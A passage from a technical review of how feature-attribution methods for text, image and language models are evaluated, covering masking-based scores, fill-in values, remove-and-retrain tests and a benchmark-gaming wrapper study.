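LIME fits a separate linear model to each input. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, trained one network, AIM, to output such a model for any input. For an input $x$, it produces a table of weights $W_x$ with one number per feature and class. During training, a second network samples sets of words to keep, marked by ones in a vector $z$, and the classifier labels the partly hidden input $z \odot x$. The linear model has to predict that label from $z$ alone:

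$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\text{CE}\bigl(\hat y(z\odot x),\ \text{softmax}(W_x^{\top} z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

CE is the cross-entropy. A third network learns to reproduce the full input's label from the kept words, which steers the sampling towards informative words. To explain a prediction, AIM selects the ten features with the highest weights in the predicted class's column of $W_x$.

The text datasets were IMDB, HateXplain (social-media posts, either normal or hateful) and AG News (news articles on four topics). AIM's post-hoc accuracy was 99.6 per cent on IMDB, where the best rival, L2X, scored 84.8. AIM scored 93.0 on HateXplain, against 80.6 for LIME, and 97.9 on AG News, against 90.1 for L2X. The HateXplain classifier was right on only 69.6 per cent of posts, so AIM often preserved a wrong label, which counts as a success in this test.

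Liang and colleagues (2020) and Vo and colleagues (2022) both tested VIBI, LIME and L2X with ten words per IMDB review, but ranked them in opposite orders. In the 2020 study, VIBI led narrowly and L2X came last. In the 2022 study, L2X led with 84.8 per cent, followed by LIME with 79.0, while VIBI fell 34 points to 56.8. The 2020 study used a convolutional network as its classifier, and the 2022 study used a GRU, which processes words in sequence. Their training settings also differed. Scores from separate papers are therefore not comparable, even when the dataset, k and the name of the method match.

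The human tests vary just as much. Given LIME's top ten words, people chose the same label as the classifier 56 per cent of the time in Chen and colleagues' study and 84 per cent in both later ones. Liang and colleagues told their raters to guess when they couldn't tell the label from the words. Vo and colleagues dropped "neutral" answers, which made up 19 per cent of the total for LIME, whereas Chen and colleagues probably counted them as errors.

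AIM did less well on images. Vo and colleagues kept 200, 300 or 400 of the 784 pixels in images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. At 200 pixels, integrated gradients preserved 99.1 per cent of labels and AIM preserved 96.2 per cent. A typical digit in this dataset has only about 150 pixels that aren't black, so these values of k barely restrict a method that selects those pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so all pixels with positive scores fit into the selection.

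### Patches and regions of photographs

Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, trained a selector only on what remains of the image after removal. It picks the patches whose removal leaves the classifier least certain of its original output, measured by running the classifier itself with those patches set to zero. On images of the digits 3 and 8, with four of 49 patches selected, it preserved 95.3 per cent of labels, compared with 94.2 for L2X and 86.8 for gradient saliency. Chen and colleagues had reported 75.9 per cent for saliency on the same digits with the same number of patches.

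The scores were much lower on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Panda and colleagues used only its birds and trucks, which their classifier told apart with 94 per cent accuracy. With 20 per cent of the pixels, their selector preserved 60 per cent of labels and L2X preserved 51 per cent, close to chance. With 40 per cent of the pixels, their selector preserved 78 per cent and L2X 66 per cent.

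*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) used a modern image network and all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its method, P2P, divides a picture into about 100 regions of similar neighbouring pixels and keeps or hides each region whole. The number of regions kept varies, because P2P adds regions until the classifier is confident enough. On average it kept 20 per cent of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 per cent on ImageNet. P2P trains the classifier together with the selector, so the main score is accuracy on the true labels rather than agreement with a frozen classifier.

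As a control, Vandenhirtz and Vogt hid pixels in an evenly spaced pattern, regardless of the image's content. On CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent of the pixels visible, accuracy was 94.6 per cent, compared with 94.5 for P2P and 95.8 for complete images. On ImageNet, accuracy was 70.7 per cent with the pattern and 68.7 with P2P.

The image size helps explain why. Vandenhirtz and Vogt enlarged every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so each original CIFAR-10 pixel covers 49 pixels. Keeping a fifth of these in an even pattern leaves about ten for every original pixel, so almost no information is lost. Setting k to 20 per cent of pixels can therefore remove a lot of information or very little, depending on whether the hidden pixels lie together. Hiding whole regions does remove information, and on ten classes from COCO, another photograph collection, P2P with 40 per cent of the pixels scored 89.5, compared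 with 86.8 for the even pattern.

### Longer texts and pretrained classifiers

Input length varies far more across the seven datasets of ERASER than across those used for learned selectors. The average input has 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Evidence Inference, with questions about what a clinical trial found, and 3,583 in BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The average is 774 for film reviews, 327 for checking claims against source texts (FEVER), 303 for reading-comprehension questions (MultiRC), 28 for common-sense questions (CoS-E), and 16 for pairs of sentences that may imply or contradict each other (e-SNLI).

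DeYoung and colleagues set k as a share of the input because input lengths vary too widely for a fixed k of ten to make much sense. The top 10 per cent is 476 tokens of an average clinical-trial article, 77 of a film review and one or two of a sentence pair. Four of the seven tasks still have only two possible answers.

For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues' classifier combined an LSTM with BERT, a network pretrained on a large body of text. The common version of BERT has about 110 million weights, about 300 times as many as L2X's film-review classifier. It accepts at most 512 tokens, fewer than the average input in three of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues found that no off-the-shelf design suited inputs of such different lengths.

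In *Learning to Explain: Generating Stable Explanations Fast* (2021), Situ, Zukerman and colleagues tested six attribution methods on BERT and two smaller relatives, keeping the top 30 per cent of words. On news articles, LIME's top words preserved every label, while random words preserved 60 per cent. On short film-review sentences, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did best, preserving 95 per cent. Kernel SHAP preserved 34 per cent, slightly less than random words at 37 per cent. Situ and colleagues also trained networks to imitate each method's ranking in a fraction of the time.

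In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) train a separate, simple model to predict the classifier's label from the selected words, without their order. Across five text datasets, with 4 to 10 words selected, the classifier's attention weights gave better selections than erasing words or using gradients.

### Language models explained by their input tokens

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. An attribution scores how much each prompt token contributes to one output token or to the whole answer. Post-hoc accuracy works poorly for generated answers because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so researchers compare probabilities or meanings instead.

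*DePass* (2025) follows the original procedure most closely. It keeps or removes the top-ranked tokens and measures the change in confidence, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Its new method outperformed the standard ones on both scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar scores for six models of up to 1.7 billion weights, but it uses only seven prompts, too few to rank methods reliably.

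Other work replaces the hard cutoff at k with soft masking, which hides parts of the input at random, with probabilities set by the attribution scores. *Noiser* (2025) points out that keeping or removing all of the top k tokens treats them as equally important, whatever their scores.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this alternative. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. Both methods rank the words the same way. But if each score is the chance of keeping a word, the first method keeps 2 words on average and the second only 1.26, so the first may look better merely because more of the text is left. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to a power that makes the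 average share of kept words equal across methods, which in effect restores a common k. They repeat the test for many such shares.

Huang and Chan applied the corrected test to Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and, in an additional evaluation, to a Llama model with 70 billion. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, did well when the test removed important tokens, but no method dominated when the test kept them.

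*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences from the prompt and uses a separate model to judge whether the new answer still implies the original output sentence. Removing the important sentences had a limited effect for every method, because a language model can write plausible text from what it memorised in training. A low score may therefore mean that the model did not need the prompt, even if the attribution correctly picked the prompt's most relevant sentences.

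In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested attributions without a top-k cut, using code-writing models of up to 32 billion weights and the commercial GPT-4.1-nano. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into the prompt, kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, and checked that the sentence's attribution was near zero.

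### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main text and image tests. Sizes are numbers of weights, approximate for the pretrained networks.

| Study | Data | Classifier and size | Unit | k and share of input | Rivals | Winner | Authors' own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2018 | IMDB; MNIST 3/8 | CNNs and LSTM, 4,000 to 351,000 | word; sentence; patch | 10 of 400 (2.5%); 1 of 15 (7%); 4 of 49 (8%) | Taylor, saliency, SHAP, LIME | L2X | yes |
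| DeYoung and colleagues, 2019 | film reviews, one of 7 datasets | BERT with LSTM, over 110 million | token | 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% | attention, LIME | LIME | no |
| Liang and colleagues, 2020 | IMDB | CNN of L2X's design, 351,000 | word | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | L2X, VIBI, LIME, SHAP and four others | new selector | yes |
| same | MNIST 3/8 | two-layer CNN | pixel | 25 of 784 (3%) | same | Gradient × Input | no |
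| same | Fashion-MNIST, pullover/coat | two-layer CNN | pixel | 64 of 784 (8%) | same | INFD | no |
| same | ImageNet, gorilla/zebra | MobileNet, 3 million | 4×4-pixel block | 10% | same, without INFD | new selector | yes |
| Treviso and Martins, 2020 | five text datasets | recurrent network with attention | word | 4 to 10 | erasure, gradient | attention | no |
| Panda and colleagues, 2021 | MNIST 3/8; Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt/shoe | two-layer CNN | patch | 4, 6, 8 of 49 (8–16%) | L2X, saliency, Grad-CAM | new selector, except Fashion-MNIST at k = 6 | mostly |
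| same | CIFAR-10, bird/truck | three-layer CNN | patch | 20, 30, 40% | same | new selector | yes |
| Situ and colleagues, 2021 | AG News; film-review sentences; CoLA | BERT, 110 million; DistilBERT, 66 million; ALBERT, 12 million | word | 30% | six methods and their imitations | LIME; LRP; no clear winner | no |
| Vo and colleagues, 2022 | IMDB; HateXplain; AG News | small GRU; LSTM with transformer layer; CNN | word | 10 of 400, 200 and 400 (2.5–5%) | L2X, LIME, VIBI, FI | AIM | yes |
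| same | MNIST 0/1/2; Fashion-MNIST, three classes | small CNN | pixel | 200, 300, 400 of 784 (26–51%) | integrated gradients, SHAP | integrated gradients, except Fashion-MNIST at k = 400 | mostly no |
| Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025 | CIFAR-10; COCO-10; ImageNet-9 | ViT-Tiny, 6 million | region | 20%; 40%; 30% | COMET, REAL-X and three others | P2P | yes |
| same | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ViT-Tiny, 6 million | region | 50% | same | COMET | no |
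| *DePass*, 2025 | two language tasks | Llama and Qwen, 1 to 7 billion | token | top-ranked tokens | standard attributions | DePass | yes |
| Huang and Chan, 2026 | classification and free text | Llama and Mistral, 7 to 70 billion | token | all shares, soft masking | attention, gradients, Value Zeroing | Grad-ELLM on removal; none on keeping | partly |

Five of the studies, by Chen, Liang, Panda, Vo, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt, introduce a new selector for text or images. They make 19 comparisons with other methods, and the new selector performs better for most values of k in 14 of them. In three of the other five, gradient-based methods performed better on small greyscale images.

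A language model with 7 billion weights is about 20,000 times as large as L2X's film-review network, and the 70-billion-weight Llama is about 200,000 times as large. Vitale and colleagues mention reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, all released by 2024, have one to several trillion weights. A model with one trillion weights is nearly three million times the size of the L2X network and 9,000 times the size of BERT. The ranking of VIBI, LIME and L2X already changed between two small film-review classifiers, so there is little reason to expect a ranking from such networks to hold for models now in use.

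### What easy tasks do to the scores

With two classes, part of the score is free. Suppose a selection settles the label for a share $q$ of inputs and the classifier picks evenly among $C$ classes for the others. Post-hoc accuracy is then

$$s = q + \frac{1-q}{C}$$

For two classes this gives $q = 2s - 1$. The 83 per cent for gorillas and zebras falls to 66 per cent, and the 60 per cent for birds and trucks falls to 20 per cent. With 1,000 classes the correction would be negligible. The formula is only a rough guide, because classifiers rarely choose classes at random when inputs are masked. Some selections do worse than chance, as Kernel SHAP's did on short film-review sentences.

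The score rises further when the evaluator can often match the classifier without well-chosen words. On AG News, Treviso and Martins' evaluator matched the classifier on 92.4 per cent of articles from ten random words and on 97.6 per cent from the ten words with the most attention, which left only about five points to separate the serious methods. On IMDB the gap was much wider, with 67.3 per cent for random words and 93.1 per cent for attention. For sentence pairs, the evaluator always saw the whole second sentence, which alone gave about 74 per cent agreement. Adding the four best words of the first sentence raised this to 78.7 per cent.

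A film review usually contains words for both labels. For every IMDB test review, Vo and colleagues used AIM to select ten words for "positive" and ten for "negative", whatever the classifier had predicted. Given only those words, the classifier assigned the requested label for 98 and 99 per cent of reviews. In a review that gave a film 3 out of 10, the words for "positive" included "superb" and "great", and those for "negative" included "poor" and "boring". Since almost any review can yield either label, preserving the original label shows only that the selected words can produce it, not that they determined the classifier's prediction on the full review.

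Digit classification has a similar shortcut, since only a few strokes separate an 8 from a 3. In Liang and colleagues' test, five of the nine methods preserved more than 98 per cent of labels with 25 pixels, so the test barely distinguished between those five.

Keeping only the top words also works poorly for CoLA, a dataset for classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, because grammaticality depends on how the words fit together. When Situ and colleagues kept 30 per cent of the words, every method preserved between 63 and 67 per cent of labels, while randomly chosen words preserved 65 per cent. The words chosen by the original methods and by their imitations led to the same label for at least 98 per cent of sentences, which suggests that the classifier gave nearly all fragments one label.

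## How much of the score depends on the way features are hidden?

L2X's classifiers were not trained on anything like ten words among 390 padding tokens, or four patches of a digit with the other 45 blacked out. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a classifier's output on such out-of-distribution inputs may reflect how unusual the input is as much as the loss of the hidden features.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. This cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information about the object, but the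 first network had never learned to use it in that form.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when hiding features lowers a particular trained classifier's confidence, the change in features is clearly the cause, but training never determined the classifier's output on the altered input. In their example, a network is trained to classify the sentiment of single words. If a mask token replaces the word, every masked input is the same lone token, which never occurs in the training data. The network's confidence on that input depends largely on its random starting weights and on training settings.

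Suppose a network gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 when the input is "wonderful" and 0.50 when the mask token replaces that word. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability, is then 0.45. A second training run with a different random seed might give 0.95 and 0.90, for a comprehensiveness of 0.05, even if the two networks agree on every real word. People expect an importance score to reflect what a classifier learned from its data, but most of the difference between these two scores comes from the seed.

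### Why keeping a few features is the harder case

Post-hoc accuracy and sufficiency keep only the top k words, while comprehensiveness deletes them. If k is ten and the input has 400 words, the first two measures hide 97.5 per cent of the input and comprehensiveness hides 2.5 per cent. At small k, post-hoc accuracy and sufficiency therefore depend on how the model handles very strange inputs, and comprehensiveness on how it handles nearly ordinary ones. At large k, the reverse is true.

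Insertion and deletion curves both cover the whole range of k, but the insertion curve gains more of its area from heavily altered images. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how far each altered photograph was from the training data by comparing its activations inside the network with those of the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was out-of-distribution, while most of the deletion score came from steps at which it was still close to the training data. This makes sense for a good attribution, because the network's confidence returns after a few insertions, when most of the picture is still missing, whereas the deletion curve is highest at the start, when the picture is almost complete.

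A small deletion avoids most of the strangeness, but not the redundancy of a review like "great, superb and beautiful".

### How the fill-in value changes the ranking

The easiest remedy is to change the fill-in value. Picard and colleagues tested how much this choice matters, using a ResNet-50, more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their fill-in values included random noise, single colours such as black or the dataset's average, shuffled pixels from the same image, and changes to the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of methods on deletion changed greatly with the fill-in value.

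The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 fill-in values and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues don't regard this as a sign of reliability, because every insertion curve starts from an out-of-distribution image and the score therefore mostly favours methods that bring the network out of that state in few steps. The insertion ranking was also less stable with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a fix, but the resulting rankings still depended on the fill-in value.

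The instability appears even in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $c_i$ lowers the output by

$$(x_i - c_i)\,w_i$$

The deletion score adds up the model's outputs after every removal, so a pixel removed early affects more terms of the sum. The lowest, and therefore best, score comes from removing pixels in descending order of how much their removal lowers the output.

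When hidden pixels are filled with black, $c_i = 0$ and the best order ranks pixels by $x_i w_i$. Picard and colleagues prove that four methods produce this order for a linear model: Gradient × Input, integrated gradients from a black baseline, occlusion, and RISE. RISE scores a pixel by the model's average output over random masks that leave that pixel visible. Gradient saliency uses only $w_i$, so it can produce a worse order.

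The colour used to hide pixels can change which attribution method scores best. For example, suppose an invented model computes $f(x) = x_1 - 2x_2$ from two pixels, a bright one with $x_1 = 0.9$ and a dark one with $x_2 = 0.1$.

| Fill-in value | Drop from hiding the bright pixel | Drop from hiding the dark pixel | Best first removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | −0.2 | bright pixel |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 | dark pixel |

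Neither answer is wrong. The bright pixel matters more compared with black, and the dark pixel matters more compared with grey.

Picard and colleagues also consider a fill-in that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel. They conclude that this makes saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, optimal. Their proof has a sign error. Noise with a positive average raises the output wherever $w_i$ is positive, so reversing the saliency order gives the lowest deletion score. The best order still changes with the fill-in, since it now depends on $w_i$ alone rather than on $x_i w_i$.

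### The search for a neutral fill-in

Picard and colleagues consider a fill-in value good if it removes the information in the hidden pixels and keeps the image close to the training data. They used the drop in the network's class scores to measure how much information was removed. Existing fill-in values that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data. With some of them, the ResNet confidently predicted a class even when the image was made entirely of the fill-in.

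Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden region with plausible content. This produces more natural images but can restore the evidence that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution marks the snow, the benchmark removes it, and the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the correct attribution scores badly. Picard and colleagues also show that inpainting can produce almost the same image from two very different masks, one structured and one random, and so give both the same deletion score.

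Their own proposal is to compute an image that is empty for one particular network. They look for an image that makes all activations in the second-to-last layer zero, so that only the constant terms of the last layer produce the class scores. To keep the image somewhat natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency to its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases $\varphi$, which determine how the frequencies line up:

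$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\;\bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into pixels, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations. The benchmark then replaces each hidden pixel with the corresponding pixel from this image.

This fill-in removed more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may miss the best solution. The activations are near zero only for the complete image, and a photograph with pieces of that image pasted into it may produce quite different activations. A better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate.

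Most researchers take a simpler precaution and try several fill-in values. *MambaLIFT* (2026) runs its test with the mean colour and then with blurred pixels, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fill-ins. Averaging can hide the disagreement between fill-ins that the extra tests should reveal. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, the same two methods always took the top two places on deletion, but their order depended on the fill-in. The study settled on attention masking, which stops a transformer from using the hidden patches at all. This avoids choosing a colour, but it works only for networks with attention.

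### A Gaussian baseline tested with mean-colour masking

The formula for the linear model also helps interpret a recent comparison of integrated gradients methods. Newer versions start from noise instead of a black image, and they replace the straight line with a curved path produced by a generative model, which is meant to make the images along the way look more natural. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) tested whether the curved path or the new starting point produced the better scores.

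They straightened the paths while keeping both endpoints, then shuffled the starting points among the images, and finally replaced the generative model with Gaussian noise, clipped to the range of pixel values. The table gives averages over three photograph datasets and two networks. The table's curved paths come from PixelDiT, one of the two generative models they tested.

| Start and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
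|---|---|---|
| Black image, straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Generated noise, curved | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Generated noise, straight | 0.137 | 0.333 |
| Generated noise, shuffled, straight | 0.125 | 0.342 |
| One Gaussian draw, straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 Gaussian draws, straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Straightening the paths made almost no difference, and a single Gaussian draw did slightly better than the generative model PixelDiT. In 48 paired tests across datasets, networks and nine measures, the single draw did significantly better than the PixelDiT paths in 23 and significantly worse in five, with no significant difference in the other 20. Against the other generative model, the single draw won 40 tests and lost none.

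Kavak and Wachinger replaced hidden pixels with the dataset's mean colour in every masking test, partly so that the fill-in would not match the black baseline of ordinary integrated gradients. But this choice helps a baseline centred on grey, such as the Gaussian noise, because the mean colour is close to grey. On their scale, black is −1, mid-grey and the average of the noise are both 0, and the mean colour of ImageNet is between −0.03 and −0.19, depending on the colour channel.

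For a linear model, integrated gradients gives pixel $i$ the attribution $(x_i - x'_i)w_i$, where $x'_i$ is the baseline. If masking replaces pixels with the mean colour $c_i$, the best deletion order follows $(x_i - c_i)w_i$. The two orders agree when the baseline equals the mean colour. A single noise draw typically differs from mid-grey by about 0.7 at each pixel, but the average of 16 draws differs by only about 0.18, so it is much closer to the mean colour. Part of the advantage of 16 draws over one, and over the black image, could therefore come from the masking. Real networks are not linear, so the size of this effect is unknown.

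The conclusion about curved paths is safer because the curved and straight versions in the second and third rows have identical endpoints, and the generative methods also start from noise. The 16-draw method also had the lowest, and therefore best, similarity between attributions for the correct class and a random other class, a measure that needs no masking. It scored 0.400, compared with 0.612 for the black baseline and 0.585 for the PixelDiT paths. Repeating the deletion and insertion tests with black and blurred fill-ins would show how much of the remaining advantage depends on using grey.

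### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs more computation, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images. The score is this network's accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy means the removed pixels were useful. They repeated this for 18 attribution methods, three datasets and several shares of removed pixels, training five networks each time.

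Some of their ImageNet results are below, as percentages of correct predictions. Guided backprop is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over those copies. The Sobel filter detects edges and ignores the classifier.

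| Ranking | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel filter | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backprop | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 39.23 | 10.41 | 53.38 |

Removing the pixels that the three gradient-based methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lowered it far more. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the first three methods were no better than a random guess and that the other two were a large improvement.

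The sign of the attributions explains part of the poor result. The three methods ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, so pixels with strong negative attributions came last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions first, which ranks pixels only by the size of their attributions, all three methods did slightly better than random. The poor result is weaker evidence against saliency as Simonyan and colleagues defined it, because their definition uses absolute values.

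The last column matters for tests that keep only the top k. SmoothGrad-Squared was among the best methods at removal, yet keeping its top tenth was no better than keeping random pixels, and keeping VarGrad's top tenth was worse. Hooker and colleagues found that keeping pixels generally separated the methods poorly. They also noticed that the two methods successful at removal tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels from across the image. Clustered pixels could explain both columns, because removing a cluster destroys an object and keeping only a cluster leaves out the rest of the scene.

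Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (ROAR), tested the effect of clustering the removed pixels on photographs of birds. Removing a random 50 per cent of the pixels left the retrained network with 71 per cent accuracy, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 per cent. Neither choice uses any information about the classifier. They also blurred existing attribution maps without using the image or the network. This can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

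A second weakness is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the attributions explain. Hooker and colleagues illustrate their method with 16 artificial features, only four of which contain information about the label. They rank the other 12 first, which they treat as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly as they remove those 12. With retraining, it stays level until they start removing the four informative features. They take this as proof that ROAR works better.

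The formula for the data allows another interpretation, because all 16 features share a common source of noise and the 12 uninformative ones contain little else. A linear model can use those 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it from the four informative features. If it does, the original model depends on all 16 features, and the test without retraining correctly detects this. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data, not what the original model used.

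ROAR also needs attributions for a whole dataset, so it can't score a single explanation. The retrained network can also use the pattern of removed pixels to help predict the class.

### Making the holes hard to see

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied the clues that removed pixels leave behind. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR removes them, but the retrained network can still classify the picture by the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad ROAR score.

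A network trained on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy when the masks came from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85 per cent for complete images.

Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills the gaps so that a network can't easily find them. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

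When neighbouring pixels are missing, their equations depend on one another, so the program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to recognise values that fit the equations exactly.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

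| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first or least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, switching the order of removal produced an unrelated ranking of the attribution methods, and skipping the retraining produced a nearly unrelated one. The rankings mostly agreed when the pixels were filled with averages of their neighbours instead. Rong and colleagues therefore skip the retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

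Agreement between versions doesn't prove that they are right, and the eight methods were all variants of integrated gradients or guided backprop. The interpolation also restores much of the removed information. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so an isolated missing pixel is restored almost unchanged, but a large missing area isn't. This should again help attributions whose top pixels are clustered. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved the ROAR score.

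### Training the classifier on masked inputs

Replacing a hidden word with an average of its neighbours makes no sense. For text, Hase and colleagues instead trained the classifier on masked inputs as well as ordinary ones. In each training step, they added a copy of every input with the same label and only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words visible. The classifier learned to predict from these fragments, so masked inputs were no longer new to it. On six text datasets, this reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of hiding words. Some made the inputs less strange to the classifier than others, but the change in training helped much more.

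This largely solves the problem in the L2X experiments, where the classifier had not learned what to output for partly hidden reviews. A classifier trained in this way can estimate how likely each label is given the visible words. If those words carry no evidence about the label, the best estimate is each label's overall frequency.

The method works only for someone who can train the classifier, and it produces a new classifier, so the benchmark doesn't show how well an attribution method explains a model already in use. Training a separate evaluator model on masked inputs leaves the original unchanged, but the scores then describe the evaluator. Random masks also differ from the masks in a benchmark. Ten words picked for their strong sentiment look different from ten random words, so the benchmark's masked inputs may still be somewhat unusual for the classifier. Hase and colleagues acknowledge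 that they can't guarantee removing all influence of the random seed.

### A wrapper that recognises masked reviews

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the scores can change when only a model's behaviour on masked inputs changes. They placed a second BERT network in front of an unchanged BERT classifier. The second network detects whether a text is an ordinary review, the selected words alone, or a review with those words removed. In the last two cases, it also guesses which label the original review received.

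The wrapper passes ordinary reviews to the classifier. When it receives only the selected words, it returns a confidence of 1 for the guessed label, and when it receives a review with those words removed, it returns 0. These are the best possible outputs for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, respectively.

The table shows the results for the film reviews in ERASER, with the top 10 per cent of tokens as the selection.

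| Attribution | Comprehensiveness, original | With wrapper | Sufficiency, original | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The wrapper did not change the predictions on ordinary reviews, so the F1 score, a measure of how well they match the true labels, stayed at 92.4. But comprehensiveness for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and random selections with the wrapper scored higher than LIME without it. (The table for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, has the same scores for random selections, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) The order of the three real methods also reversed, with LIME falling from the highest comprehensiveness to the lowest. With the wrapper, the score depends mostly on how well the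 detector recognises each method's selections.

Sufficiency changed less because it had little room to improve. The original classifier's average confidence was already 85.8 per cent on the selected words alone. With those words removed, its confidence was still 77.7 per cent, and the wrapper reduced this to 1.6 per cent.

The experiment proves that a classifier's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can change from poor to nearly perfect while its predictions on ordinary inputs, and its explanations of them, stay the same. Removing the selected words changes the wrapped classifier's output only because the removal triggers the detector, which never happens when someone submits an ordinary review. This counts against the objection that the wrapped classifier is simply a different model whose output really does depend on those words.

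This result does not show that ordinary classifiers behave this way. Hsia and colleagues had to train a separate detector for each combination of classifier and attribution method, and normal training does not reward a network for detecting a benchmark. The trick also requires control over the classifier, so nobody can use a wrapper to favour one attribution method when researchers compare several on the same frozen classifier. Accidental dependence on how features are hidden is the more realistic concern. In Hooker and colleagues' first test, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent on images that still contained enough information for 63.53 per cent accuracy.

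## Can a method score well by encoding the answer in its selection?

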